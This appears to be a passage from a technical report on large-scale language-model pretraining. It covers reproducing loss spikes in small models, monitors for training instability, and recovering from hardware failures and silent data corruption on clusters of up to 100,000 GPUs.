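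- Runs that used 32 bits throughout stayed stable with all five random seeds, even though their logits grew too.

The researchers then replaced Adam in the output layer with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which follows a running average of the gradient without rescaling each parameter's update separately. The logits stopped growing and the late failures disappeared. Using the z-loss or subtracting the average vector after every step also prevented the failures.

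These experiments reproduce the length of a large run but not its size. The 28-million-parameter models made about 122,000 updates each. By the 6ND rule, that takes 2.7 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about two hours on one of the chips in the hypothetical run described earlier. However, the failures appeared at a learning rate of 0.1, 125 times the peak rate of K2-Horizon's smallest model. The researchers also turned off weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters and delays this failure. They acknowledge that their findings may not fully carry over to spikes that arise naturally in larger models.

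### Random text in the training data

Engineers have long suspected that junk in web text destabilises training. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* by inserting random tokens into clean text and training models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters. They trained each configuration 20 times with different random seeds, and counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its lowest value for at least 600 steps.

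No run on clean data diverged. No 540-million-parameter model diverged when 30% of the tokens were noise, but all did at 70%. Noise drawn from only five tokens was the most destabilizing, and the choice of those five made little difference. Deeper models were much more likely to diverge, while width had little effect. A 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 15% of its runs with only 5% noise.

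Small models make it practical to repeat a run 20 times, which helps because some configurations diverged with one seed and trained normally with another. If a team changes a setting on a frontier run and the spikes stop, it has only one outcome to go on, and the spikes may have stopped by chance.

The study also uses attention logits to distinguish divergence caused by noise from divergence caused by too high a learning rate. At step 1,000, the largest logit exceeded about 4,000 in the runs that diverged because of the learning rate. In the runs that diverged because of noise, it was at least about 1,800, and the logits never exceeded 4,000. Query-key normalisation prevented every noise-induced divergence, even at 70% noise.

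An engineer could not copy these thresholds directly to another model. Wortsman and colleagues put the danger level for logits at 10,000, partly because they measured later in training, and the healthy 7-billion-parameter model in the previous section had logits of about 4,800. Engineers can still use the method of comparing internal measurements to tell one cause from another.

### A failure that needed the full width

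Yandex's report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) gives the clearest example of reproducing a large-run failure in a smaller model. It describes a mixture-of-experts model with 80 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are used per token. The team predicted the model's best learning rate from models with roughly 5 and 10 billion parameters. The prediction depended heavily on the text used to measure the loss. Held-out training documents gave 0.00051, while text whose loss tracked benchmark scores more closely gave 0.00082.

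In a preliminary run at the predicted rate, the experts' outputs grew rapidly and the loss spiked. The team's smaller models had shown nothing of the kind, and the engineers first suspected that the rate was too high. They then trained a model with fewer layers but the same width and the same number of experts per token, and it failed in the same way. The cost of a training step is roughly proportional to the number of layers, so a 12-layer version of this 48-layer model would cost about a quarter as much to train. That made it practical to try one fix after another:

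| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Penalty on the router's logits | Still unstable |
| Different method of balancing tokens among experts | Still unstable, but kept because benchmark scores rose |
| Hard limit on values inside the experts | Lower benchmark scores |
| Extra learned scaling after normalisation | Smaller values, but outliers remained |
| The extra scaling and a simpler unit inside the experts | Stable, but lower benchmark scores |
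| The extra scaling and learned weights for combining earlier layers | Stable, but about 5% slower |
| Penalty on the experts' outputs | Stable, with no loss in benchmark scores and without the slowdown |

The last fix applies the z-loss to the experts' outputs instead of the output logits. If all 2,048 outputs for a token are near zero, log Z is 7.6. If one rises to 50, so does log Z, and nearly all of the penalty's gradient falls on that output. With this penalty, the full model trained stably at the predicted rate.

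The team could diagnose the failure with little compute, but only after a larger run had revealed it. Until then, nobody knew which features a small model had to keep. Those features also differ between failures. Zhang and colleagues found that depth made noise more dangerous, whereas Yandex's engineers could remove layers and still reproduce the spike.

### Whether it is the same failure

Molybog and colleagues objected to such experiments in general because a spike provoked in a small model may have a different cause and cure from one in a large model. Some newer results support this objection. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) reports "Slingshot" spikes, which come from rounding errors, in six of seven combinations of small network and dataset. According to Chen and colleagues, language models in the same work showed abnormal logit growth but no Slingshot spikes.

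Chen and colleagues also provoked brief spikes. Skipping the batch that triggered a spike and restoring the optimizer's earlier state only delayed the next one, which is consistent with the view that bad data is not the whole cause. But the spikes mostly disappeared when they gave the normalisation layers an adjustable scale, which many current models have. An engineer who practised on the version without this scale would be learning to fix a problem that those models rarely have.

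Other evidence weakens the objection. Molybog and colleagues proposed a mechanism that begins when gradients in the early layers shrink below Adam's constant ε. Wortsman and colleagues found that gradients shrink as models grow and as the learning rate rises. In a 4.8-billion-parameter model with a learning rate of 0.3, they fell to about the size of ε, so the starting condition can arise in a model less than a hundredth the size of Meta's largest. Updates became too small and the model learned less, but the chain reaction in the proposed mechanism did not follow. Molybog and colleagues had suggested lowering ε in large models, and here lowering it from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss.

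The objection is therefore strongest for sudden spikes, which Wortsman and colleagues deliberately left out of their experiments, and much weaker for slow divergence. A similar loss curve is poor evidence that two models share a fault, since many faults make the loss rise. The evidence is much stronger when the same internal quantity grows in both models and the same remedy works in both. The two logit problems and the failure at Yandex meet both conditions.

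### Alarms inside the model

Small models are also useful for building monitors that detect a fault before the loss changes. In *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged the training of an 8-billion-parameter mixture of experts by removing digits from numbers used in the backward pass of FlashAttention, a widely used fast attention program. At the harshest setting, the loss began to rise around step 19,000.

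Their monitor looks at how the attention weights have changed over the last 500 steps. If 500 errors of size 1 point in random directions along a line, they mostly cancel and add up to about 22. If they all point the same way, they add up to 500. A rounding error with a consistent bias therefore concentrates the change in a few directions, which shows up in a quantity called the stable rank:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

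The σ's are the singular values of the change, which measure its strength in each independent direction, and σ₁ is the largest. A change with ten equally strong directions has a stable rank of 10, and a change with a single dominant direction has a stable rank near 1.

By step 15,000, the stable rank of the change in the weights was 51% of its value in an undamaged run, while the loss was still falling and scores on a standard benchmark were still improving. The stable rank of the weights themselves had barely dropped, to 96% of normal, because they also contain everything from earlier in training. Measuring the change provided a warning about 4,000 steps before the loss started rising, which would be five hours on the hypothetical run.

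A second monitor uses the entropy −Σ p_i log p_i to measure how evenly the router spreads its probabilities over the experts. With 128 experts, the entropy is 4.85 if all are equally likely and falls towards zero if the router always favours one. At step 15,000, the damage to attention had changed the entropy by less than 0.6%. Changing the strength of load balancing had a large effect on the router's entropy but little on the attention monitor. Together, the two monitors can help an engineer work out which part of the model is failing.

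Choosing which quantity to monitor takes some care, because a quantity can differ widely between models that work well. For example, some teams monitor how similar the router's weights are for different experts. That similarity is close to 0 in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models and about 0.5 in one Qwen3.5 model.

The main weakness of the attention monitor is that it needs a healthy run for comparison. Even a healthy update can be concentrated in a few directions, so a low stable rank by itself is weak evidence of a fault. Huang and colleagues had an undamaged run to compare against and knew what they had broken. Engineers on a frontier run would have neither advantage when deciding whether a bend in the curve justified stopping training.

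### How much scale each failure needs

The attention and output logit failures, including those that rounding causes late in training, can be reproduced in a small model with an unreasonably high learning rate, so engineers can practise on them for almost nothing. They are also the best understood instabilities, and modern large runs normally protect against them from the start.

Other failures can be reproduced only by keeping one aspect of a large run at full size. For Yandex's failure, that was the model's width. A long run can also be very unstable even when the model is fairly small. K2-Horizon's 7-billion-parameter model trained on 22 trillion tokens at an ordinary learning rate, and the team rolled it back 43 times. One rollback discarded 22,124 steps, five times as many as the largest rollback on the 375-billion-parameter model. Nobody deliberately caused the spikes that led to these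 rollbacks, and their cause is unknown, so such a run is the closest available substitute for a very large one. The 7-billion-parameter run took about 9 × 10²³ operations, or nearly a month on 1,000 of the hypothetical chips.

Two failures have so far appeared only in large models. One is the chain reaction in Adam, for which the evidence comes from models with 65 and 546 billion parameters. The other is the cycle of outliers and routing that DeepSeek's engineers suspected in DeepSeek-V4. This group could shrink, since it would have included Yandex's failure until someone thought of removing layers to reproduce it in a small model.

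A compute cap would therefore affect this skill unevenly. The cap of 10²⁴ operations in the earlier example would permit every small experiment described here, the long 7-billion-parameter run, and Yandex's full pretraining run, which took about 3 × 10²³. It would rule out training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which took about 10²⁵. A cap of 10²² would also rule out the long 7-billion-parameter run, and engineers would then practise mostly on failures that others had already explained.

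## Keeping a run going when chips fail

A team that trains small models rarely has to deal with broken hardware. At one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, which is typical of recent GPUs, the 78-minute proxy run on 64 chips has about a 1 in 600 chance of losing a chip. The hypothetical frontier run on 100,000 chips would lose one every half hour, or about 2,500 over its 52 days.

### Why failures grow with the number of chips

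Large runs normally train synchronously: the chips wait for one another at every step, so one dead chip stops them all. If each of K chips fails at random about once every m hours, independently of the rest, the job's mean time to failure (MTTF) is

MTTF = m / K

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's pretraining job, which ran on up to 16,384 GPUs, stopped 466 times in 54 days. Of these stops, 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Hardware was the confirmed or suspected cause of 78% of the unexpected stops. Effective training time, the share of elapsed time spent on progress the run kept, was still above 90%. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* derives the figure of 50,000 hours between failures per GPU from this record.

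The proportional rule is only a rough guide. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), which covers two Meta clusters, gives a mean time to failure of 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 GPUs and 1.8 hours for 16,384, and projects 14 minutes for 131,072. The last two figures follow from one cluster's rate of 6.5 failures per 1,000 servers a day, with eight GPUs per server. At that rate, the 1,024-GPU jobs should have averaged 29 hours between failures, not 7.9. The other cluster had only 2.34 failures per 1,000 servers a day, and failure rates also varied between 2.5 and 17.5 over time. A forecast for a new cluster could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

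### How often to save

After a failure, a synchronous job goes back to its last checkpoint and repeats the work it has lost. Frequent checkpoints reduce that loss, but each one takes time to save. Let c be the time that training pauses for a save, t the time between saves and M the MTTF. Saving takes up a fraction c/t of the run. A failure comes on average halfway between two saves, so the run loses t/2 of work in every period M. The total fraction lost is

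L(t) = c/t + t/(2M)

Setting the derivative, −c/t² + 1/(2M), to zero gives the best interval and the overhead that goes with it:

t = √(2cM) and L = √(2c/M)

For Llama 3, Epoch AI estimates that a save took 2.5 seconds, so the best interval was about four minutes and the overhead 2.1%.

The formula leaves out the time R that the job needs to restart after each failure. Restarts take up a further fraction R/M of the run's time, however often the job saves. The table compares the two losses of time for a save of 2.5 seconds and a restart of 10 minutes. The MTTF for 1,024 GPUs comes from Meta's research clusters, and the MTTF for 100,000 GPUs is Meta's later estimate.

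| | 1,024 GPUs | 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| MTTF | 7.9 hours | 18 minutes |
| Best time between saves | 6.3 minutes | 73 seconds |
| Time lost to saving and repeated work | 1.3% | 6.8% |
| Time lost to restarts | 2.1% | 56% |

Between the two columns, the mean time to failure (MTTF) falls by a factor of 26. The share of time lost to restarts rises by the same factor, but the share lost to saving rises only by its square root, about five. Even instant saves would recover less than 7% of the larger job's time.

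*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can save after every step while slowing training by less than 1%. It copies each chip's state into the ordinary memory of the chip's own machine and of a second machine when the network is idle. The second machine is in a different part of the job, so removing a whole group of suspect machines cannot destroy both copies. On 16,384 GPUs, each save paused training for 0.02 seconds.

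Epoch AI concludes that hardware failures won't limit the size of training runs, but this holds only if engineers can keep restarts very short. By its estimate, a job would need about 70 million GPUs before its mean time to failure (MTTF) fell to 2.5 seconds, the time a save takes. That threshold ignores restarts. If each restart took five minutes, Epoch AI's rough estimate of Llama 3's recovery time, restarts alone would use up the whole MTTF at 600,000 GPUs. Epoch AI acknowledges that a lot of engineering remains to be done.

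### What a restart consists of

Meta's *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed published account of restarts near 100,000 GPUs. It first describes a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs, where restarting everything after a failure worked well and effective training time was 95% to 97%. With 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, the job stopped every 2.6 hours, so each stop lost between five and eight minutes of training.

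At 100,000 GPUs, the team estimates a failure every 18 minutes and a restart of up to 10 minutes. That leaves eight minutes of training in every 18, or 44%. The restart has four parts:

- **Finding a replacement.** If the job gives back all its GPUs and asks for a new set, this can take five minutes. A few GPUs on standby remove most of the delay.
- **Setting up connections.** The chips must open channels to one another before they can exchange data. This took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000, even with Meta's own faster software.
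- **Loading.** The machines start the training program, read the checkpoint and check their own health. This part hardly grows with scale.
- **The first step.** A normal step takes about 20 seconds, but the first one after a restart can take several minutes, because the chips have to compile programs and fill their queues of training data.

The team wanted to repeat these measurements because some parts vary a lot between restarts, but experiments of this size were too expensive.

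The 44% estimate is generous because it leaves out the work the job has to repeat. Meta's system writes a full checkpoint to storage every 100 steps, or 33 minutes. The simple formula is inaccurate when failures come more often than checkpoints. Epoch AI's analysis gives the exact expected time from one checkpoint to the next as M(e^(t/M) − 1) + c. With an MTTF of 18 minutes, the job would need about 97 minutes to make 33 minutes of progress, even if every restart were instant.

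Engineers have no reason to speed up connection setup on a small cluster. Below 1,000 GPUs it takes tens of seconds, according to *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), which describes Meta's software for exchanging data between chips. In *MegaScale* (2024), an earlier ByteDance system, setup originally took 1,047 seconds on 2,048 GPUs. Chips exchange data in many overlapping groups, and each time one group connected, every process in the job waited for all the others. Larger jobs also have more groups, so the waiting grew with the square of the job's size. The engineers improved how processes synchronised, and they reordered the setup to avoid most of these waits. Setup then took less than 5 seconds on 2,048 GPUs and less than 30 seconds on more than 10,000.

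### Restarting one replica instead of the whole job

Salpekar and colleagues concluded that they couldn't shorten a full restart enough, so they arranged for most of the job to avoid it. They divided 98,304 GPUs into 12 replicas, groups of 8,192 GPUs that each hold a complete copy of the model and exchange only gradients with one another. The system then handles a failure in four stages:

1. A chip fails, and the other replicas wait for its gradients. After 60 seconds they give up.
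2. The 11 healthy replicas agree on who is still present, rebuild the exchange without the failed replica and repeat the step if necessary.
3. They go on training while the failed replica gets a new machine and restarts.
4. The restarted replica copies the model's current state from a healthy one. The others are already computing the next step, so it contributes a gradient of zero to that step. All 12 replicas then apply the same total gradient and end up with identical models.

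The zero gradient saves a lot of time. In most systems with several copies, a copy that falls behind must redo the work it missed, and the others may have to slow down until it catches up. Here the copy doesn't have to redo that work, because the summed gradient already contains its effect.

The team tried this once, briefly, on 98,000 H100 GPUs in four buildings. When they killed a replica, training stopped for about three minutes, longer than they expected. A bug caused 45 seconds of the delay. Equipment that prevents abrupt changes in power consumption caused another 45 seconds when it reacted to nearly 100,000 GPUs stopping at once. After the replica rejoined, the next step took two minutes, adding about 100 seconds of waiting.

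The measured delays add up to 4.7 minutes, but the team's headline figure is three. That is roughly what would remain after removing the two unexpected delays, for which the team has found solutions that it has not yet tested at full scale. In an 18-minute period, the job would then train for eight minutes at full strength, stand still for three and run with 11 of its 12 replicas for seven:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

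With a stall of 4.7 minutes, the same calculation gives 71%. Both results are well above 44%, but they assume that failures happen one at a time. If failures are random and 18 minutes apart on average, there is a 43% chance that another will happen during the 10 minutes it takes to repair a replica. The team killed only one replica in its test.

When replicas are lost, some steps also train on less data, which might harm the model. To check this, the team trained small mixture-of-experts models on 256 GPUs and removed up to three replicas at a time, in some cases for 4,000 steps. The loss fluctuated but ended where it would have been without failures. Salpekar and colleagues admit that extrapolating from 256 GPUs to 100,000 is questionable, though almost nobody could afford the full-scale comparison.

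Google used a similar method in production while training Gemini 2.5. After a local failure, the system continued with fewer "slices" of chips (*Gemini 2.5* (2025)). Each interruption lasted tens of seconds instead of 10 minutes or more, and the run kept about 97% of its speed while the missing slice recovered. The chips spent 93.4% of the run computing. About half of the remaining time went to routine reconfigurations and half to rare cases in which the method failed. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) gives a comparable figure of 97% for Gemini 1.0, against the 93.4% for Gemini 2.5. Gemini 1.0 used fewer chips, so better recovery did not entirely make up for the larger scale of Gemini 2.5.

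### Eighteen minutes or fifty

Meta's figure of 18 minutes is hard to reconcile with its own record at 32,000 GPUs. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has 12,500 servers. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, it would be interrupted about 29 times a day, or once every 50 minutes. A failure every 18 minutes would require 6.4 failures per 1,000 servers a day, almost three times as many.

That rate is close to the 6.5 that Meta measured on one of its research clusters years earlier, so the estimate may come from there. Alternatively, servers may actually fail more often in a larger, newer cluster, where more of the network lies between buildings and engineers have had less time to remove weak machines. On the 32,000-GPU job, faulty GPU computation had once been the main cause of interruptions, but it caused only 7.4% after engineers targeted specific faults and aggressively removed bad GPUs.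 GPU memory became the main cause, at 23%. Failures of devices on the PCIe connection inside each server rose from almost nothing to 18%, partly because a firmware bug stopped storage drives from accepting writes.

If failures came 50 minutes apart, restarting the whole job each time would leave 80% effective training time, the same as the new method achieves when they come 18 minutes apart. The new method would still do better, at 93%, but preventing failures helps as much as recovering from them quickly. Prevention depends on knowing how a particular generation of hardware breaks, which engineers learn mainly by running a lot of it.

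### How many machines to keep in reserve

Restarting quickly requires spare machines that are ready to start, but they do no training while they wait. To decide how many to keep, ByteDance assumes that machines fail independently, each with the same probability on a given day, so the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. It keeps enough spares to cover 99% of cases, which means four spares for 1,024 machines with 16 GPUs each. The spares have already run hardware tests and loaded the software, so they can join as soon as they receive a signal. Wan and colleagues found that this made recovery up to 11 times as fast as putting the whole job back in the queue, even after allowing for an occasional switch failure that removes 32 machines at once.

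The choice is more complicated on newer hardware, where a rack can hold 72 GPUs with links so fast that the training software treats them as one unit. One broken tray of two GPUs can then put all 72 out of use. Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani (2026), in *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs*, calculated the best arrangement of spares for a Meta cluster of 1,024 racks in four zones. If each tray failed every 20,000 hours, each rack had some other fault every 10,000 hours and repairs took a day, about 11 of the 256 racks in a zone would be under repair at any time. Because that number fluctuates, Meta would need 22 spare racks per zone if it kept only whole racks in reserve.

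Leaving eight GPUs idle in every rack lets the cluster get about 2% more done, although it sets aside more GPUs in total. A rack can then lose a tray and keep working, so only 1.4% of racks have to be kept entirely in reserve, and the working GPUs can use the power that the idle ones don't need. Smaller units of 18 GPUs would need fewer spares, but the model would train more slowly on them.

Even in the best arrangement, only about 69% of the cluster's GPU time goes into productive training, counting idle spares as a loss. Each failure takes 60 seconds to detect and six minutes to restart from, and about two minutes of work has to be repeated. These figures come from formulas that Quirk and colleagues checked against a simulator. The formulas and the simulator agreed to within 1%, but they share assumptions about failure rates and repair times, so a real cluster could behave differently.

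### Recovering on the same chips

Many failures leave the hardware usable. A network link may drop out briefly, or an error may ruin a small part of a GPU's memory and kill the training program. In *Leto*, Kim, Kim and Kim (2026) built a system that recovers from such failures without moving the work elsewhere or going back to a checkpoint. A separate program on each machine holds the model's state, so the state survives when the training program dies. A second copy of the training program, which has already done most of its start-up work, then takes over. The system reconstructs damaged parts of the state using extra data kept in ordinary memory. It also applies each update in small pieces so that it can finish one that a failure interrupts.

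On clusters of 6 and 72 A100 GPUs, Leto recovered in 6 to 19 seconds, depending on the model. For one model on 64 GPUs, it took 19 seconds, compared with 88 for the best existing method. Most of the gain came from not repeating work.

How much this would help a frontier run depends on the share of failures that leave the hardware usable. Wan and colleagues report that a simple restart fixed 22.7% of failures in 19 ByteDance jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs. In a 256-GPU cluster study that Kim and colleagues cite, the share was 73%. Kim and colleagues also simulated 131,072 GPUs with a failure every 10 minutes. Effective training time was 95% to 96% if every failure left the hardware usable, compared with 83% to 85% for the best existing method. If only half did, the advantage shrank to about four percentage points, and at ByteDance's share it would presumably be smaller.

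The simulated cluster probably recovers too easily. The existing method can reach 83% or more with a failure every 10 minutes only if it loses about two minutes or less to each failure. On Meta's real cluster of 98,000 GPUs, a full restart took up to 10 minutes. A simulator built from measurements on a small cluster can miss delays that appear only on a large one.

In *SPARe*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the restart altogether. Each group of chips also holds the data of several other groups, so when a machine fails, the remaining machines reorder their work and compute the failed machine's share of the gradient. This requires two to three times the computation, a large added expense on a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In simulations with up to 600,000 GPUs, the method shortened training by 40% to 50% compared with conventional duplication.

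### Which results come from large clusters

The evidence for these methods varies a great deal in quality:

| Source | Tested on | Effective training time |
|---|---|---|
| Salpekar and colleagues, whole job restarts | About 32,000 GPUs in production | 95–97% |
| Wan and colleagues | 9,600 GPUs in production, for three months | Up to 97% |
| *Gemini 2.5* | Several groups of 8,960 chips in production | 93.4% |
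| Salpekar and colleagues, one replica restarts | One short test on 98,000 GPUs | 80%, calculated |
| Quirk and colleagues | Formulas and simulation for 73,728 GPUs | 66–69% |
| Kim and colleagues | 6 and 72 GPUs, with failures injected | 91–98% |
| Kim and colleagues | Simulation of 131,072 GPUs | 95–96% if all failures leave the hardware usable |
| Lee and colleagues | Simulation of up to 600,000 GPUs | Training 40–50% shorter than with duplication |

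The percentages are not strictly comparable. For example, Google's measures the time chips spent computing, and only Quirk and colleagues' explicitly subtracts idle spares. The production results all come from jobs on well under 100,000 GPUs. OpenAI's engineers must have dealt with the same problem when they trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000, but the most detailed public evidence at that size comes from a single short test by Meta.

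### What engineers can practise on a small cluster

Engineers can write and test most recovery software on a few dozen GPUs by causing failures on purpose. *FailBench* (Aljbab, 2026) standardizes this test by applying the same schedule of failures to seven ways of dividing up the training and eight recovery methods, all on one cluster. Planning needs even less hardware, since an engineer can use a simulator such as *AIReSim* (2026) to vary the failure rate and the number of spares and look for the cheapest combination.

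Engineers can also use CPUs in place of GPUs to find and fix at least some problems of scale without a large cluster. Before its large cluster was ready, Meta's team emulated training on 100,000 GPUs with CPUs, replacing the heavy computation with dummy modules that only pass on the shape of the data. In the emulation, the replicas needed nine seconds to agree on which of them were healthy. The engineers cut this to 0.7 seconds, and measured the same time when they later ran the software on the real GPUs.

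However, the emulation could not test code that runs on the GPUs, and the full-scale test still produced surprises. The power equipment caused a delay because a whole cluster stopped drawing power at the same moment, which a CPU emulation cannot reproduce. An engineer who knew about this problem could now write a test for it, but Meta's team first had to see it on a real cluster. Even without any halt on training, the team had to wait for another chance to use one.

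A small cluster also has few failures to learn from. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 55 days on a cluster of 504 B200 GPUs. There were about 17 faults in its breakdown, since the two GPUs that dropped out of their servers made up 11.8% of them. A team running 100,000 GPUs, with a failure every 18 minutes, would see 17 in about five hours. Engineers on a small cluster can inject more failures, but only of kinds they have already thought of, and usually ones that are easy to detect. In Leto's experiments, for example, a monitor noticed each killed program within a second. By contrast, about 11% of incidents on ByteDance's clusters were hangs, slowdowns or invalid numbers, which give no clear sign of the machine responsible.

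The software also changes during a long run. Code and data changes accounted for 17.3% of the incidents that Wan and colleagues counted, and some errors in new code don't show up in small tests. In two production jobs, undoing a recent change fixed between 7% and 11% of incidents. A failure just after an update could come from either the new code or the hardware, so ByteDance's system tries likely remedies in a fixed order, starting with hardware checks and a plain restart, then restoring the older code. Much of this skill is now built into the software and would survive a halt, as long as the clusters it was written for did not change.

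Recovery from failures depends mainly on the number of chips and much less on how long they run, so a team could still practise it under a cap on computation. Under the cap of 10²⁴ operations in the earlier example, 100,000 chips could train together for about seven hours. At Meta's estimated rate they would have 23 failures in that time, more than the 504-GPU cluster had in two months, and the team could start another run the next day. The team would get no practice with the late stages of a long run, when ByteDance's jobs failed more often. A limit of 10,000 chips per organisation would restrict practice much more. Failures would come about three hours apart and rarely overlap, so restarting the whole job would work well enough that nobody would need the harder methods.

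## Finding faults that raise no error

Before recovery software can replace a broken machine, someone has to identify it. Some faults make the loss go wrong, slow the job down, or leave every chip waiting for the others, without logging an error message. Engineers then have to trace the symptom to one machine among thousands, or to one line of code, while an expensive cluster stands idle or trains on incorrect values.

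### Why rare errors become routine

Silent data corruption is a hardware error that gives a wrong result without raising an alarm. Chips protect data in memory with error-correcting codes, which store a few extra bits alongside the data. The usual codes can repair one flipped bit and detect two, but they may miss three. They also don't protect against mistakes the chip makes while calculating. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, attribute most cases in large runs to hidden defects that cause errors only under certain conditions or after long stress.

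Meta blamed silent corruption for six of the interruptions in its 54-day Llama 3 run. On 16,384 GPUs, that is one incident per 3.5 million GPU-hours, or about one every 400 years on a single GPU. At the same rate, the 78-minute proxy run on 64 chips would have about a 1 in 40,000 chance of an incident, and the hypothetical run on 100,000 chips would average one every 35 hours.

A few bad machines cause most of these errors. In Meta's recurring job on 32,000 GPUs, numerical faults caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5% of the total. At the job's overall rate of interruptions, that is about one every two days. Salpekar and colleagues report that Meta's engineers traced all 37 to seven servers. The job used about 4,000 servers at a time, so a team with eight servers would have had roughly a 1.4% chance of getting one of the seven.

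One faulty machine can damage the whole model, because averaging the gradients spreads its error to every copy. The copies still match, so comparing them afterward doesn't show that an error occurred or which machine caused it.

### What a faulty machine does to training

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 servers that a cloud platform had withdrawn because they computed wrong results. They trained the same model on each faulty server and on a healthy one, using software that performed every operation in a fixed order, so any difference had to come from the hardware. The faults varied widely. On one server, 2.9% of the values from the attention layers were wrong in the forward pass. On another, about one value in 100 trillion was wrong, and only in part of the backward pass. Three servers made no errors in this test but did in a later one.

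The loss showed almost no sign of the faults. In pretraining, all 15 faulty servers had the same loss curve as the healthy ones, even though their weights were drifting away from the correct values. The error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's size. The weights drifted at similar rates on most servers, regardless of how often each one made errors, which suggests that small errors mainly put training on a different path to a similar model.

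Training a finished model further on specific tasks was riskier. On one set of questions, the loss spiked on three of the faulty servers. It recovered on two, but on the third it spiked near the end of training, and the model finished with an accuracy of zero, compared with 91% on a healthy server. These tests were short and each used a single server, so they may understate what corruption does over months. They still show why engineers find it hard to decide how much to spend on detecting it. Most errors did no lasting harm, and stopping 100,000 chips for each one would waste far more training than the errors do.

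Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped bits in the matrix multiplications of small models to find out which errors matter, in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*. A bfloat16 number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits that set its scale and seven bits for its digits. Flipping a digit bit changes the number by at most half, while flipping the highest exponent bit multiplies or divides it by 2¹²⁸. In their first experiment, only flips that changed a number by a factor of 256 or more had a measurable effect on the final loss.

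The experiments also suggest a way to tell corruption from instability in the model itself. In an unstable model, attention logits usually grow over many steps. When the researchers corrupted the attention calculation, the logits jumped abruptly to values between 3,000 and 3 × 10²⁰.

Gradient clipping can hide a very large error. Most training software limits the gradient's overall size G to a threshold τ by multiplying the gradient by τ/G whenever G exceeds τ. If a fault makes G infinite, that factor is zero, so the update ignores the whole batch and the parameters move only according to Adam's average of older gradients. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that one faulty chip in a large run could waste a step's work by thousands of others this way, though they tested only a single GPU.

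### Comparing machines that should agree

Meta's automation handled most of the other interruptions on the 32,000-GPU job, but engineers often had to investigate numerical faults by hand. Finding the cause took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 consecutive parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than 10 million. All 32 belonged to one expert in one layer, so the engineers worked out which server held that part of the model and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. This approach works only if the damage does not spread.

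For harder cases, Meta built a test that runs the same training job separately on each server and compares the results. Ordinary training software is unsuitable because even healthy chips can get different answers from the same data. Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Meta's engineers therefore fixed the data for every step, turned off the fast attention programs and made the remaining software use repeatable methods. After a set number of steps, all healthy servers should have exactly the same checkpoint, so any server with a different one is suspect.

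A matching checkpoint doesn't prove that a server is healthy. If a defect causes one error every five hours on average, a one-hour test will miss it 82% of the time, and an eight-hour test 20%. ByteDance engineers needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the machines causing a fault that affected only one type of number. Wan and colleagues report that NVIDIA's diagnostic tool catches only 70% of the faulty hardware in their clusters.

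Measuring more closely can also hide a fault. One of the servers tested by Ma and colleagues erred very rarely in 4,000 steps when they checked the output of every layer, but its gradients were wrong at every step when they checked only once per step. The extra checks had left the chips less busy, and this defect apparently showed up mainly under heavy use.

ByteDance's last resort is to replay a reduced version of the real job on parts of the cluster. Suppose 24 machines are numbered 0 to 23. The system first replays the job on six groups of four neighbours, and the fault appears in the group with machines 12 to 15. It then regroups the machines by the remainder after dividing their number by six, and the fault appears in the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19. Only machine 13 was in both groups. Two rounds can be enough for a much larger cluster, if only one machine is faulty and the fault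 appears both times. Only 1.23% of failures in 19 large jobs reached this test, but faults that produced invalid numbers took 71 minutes on average to resolve, while every other type of incident in the comparison took less than two.

### Repeating suspicious steps

Google builds the comparison into the training run. In *Gemini* (2023), its report on the first Gemini models, Google expected silent corruption to affect training every week or two. Finding the faulty machine on such runs could take many hours, and engineers then had to repeat many steps that might be corrupt.

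When Google trained Gemini 2.5, the system immediately repeated any step whose measurements looked suspicious. The software was deterministic, so healthy chips would produce exactly the same result. The system also compared checksums, short numbers computed from each chip's intermediate results, to find where any difference began. It usually identified a newly faulty chip within a few minutes and removed it from the job.

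*Gemini 2.5* reports that the system repeated about 0.25% of steps and that 6% of those repeats revealed real corruption, which is 0.015% of all steps, or about one in 6,700. At the same rates, the hypothetical run of a million steps would have 2,500 repeats and 150 corrupted steps. The other 2,350 would be false alarms, but each would add only one extra step, so Google could use a very sensitive alarm. The true share of corrupted steps is probably higher than 0.015%, because an error that leaves the measurements looking normal does not trigger a repeat. The figure also does not show whether corruption has become more common since 2023, because the older estimate counted incidents, not steps.

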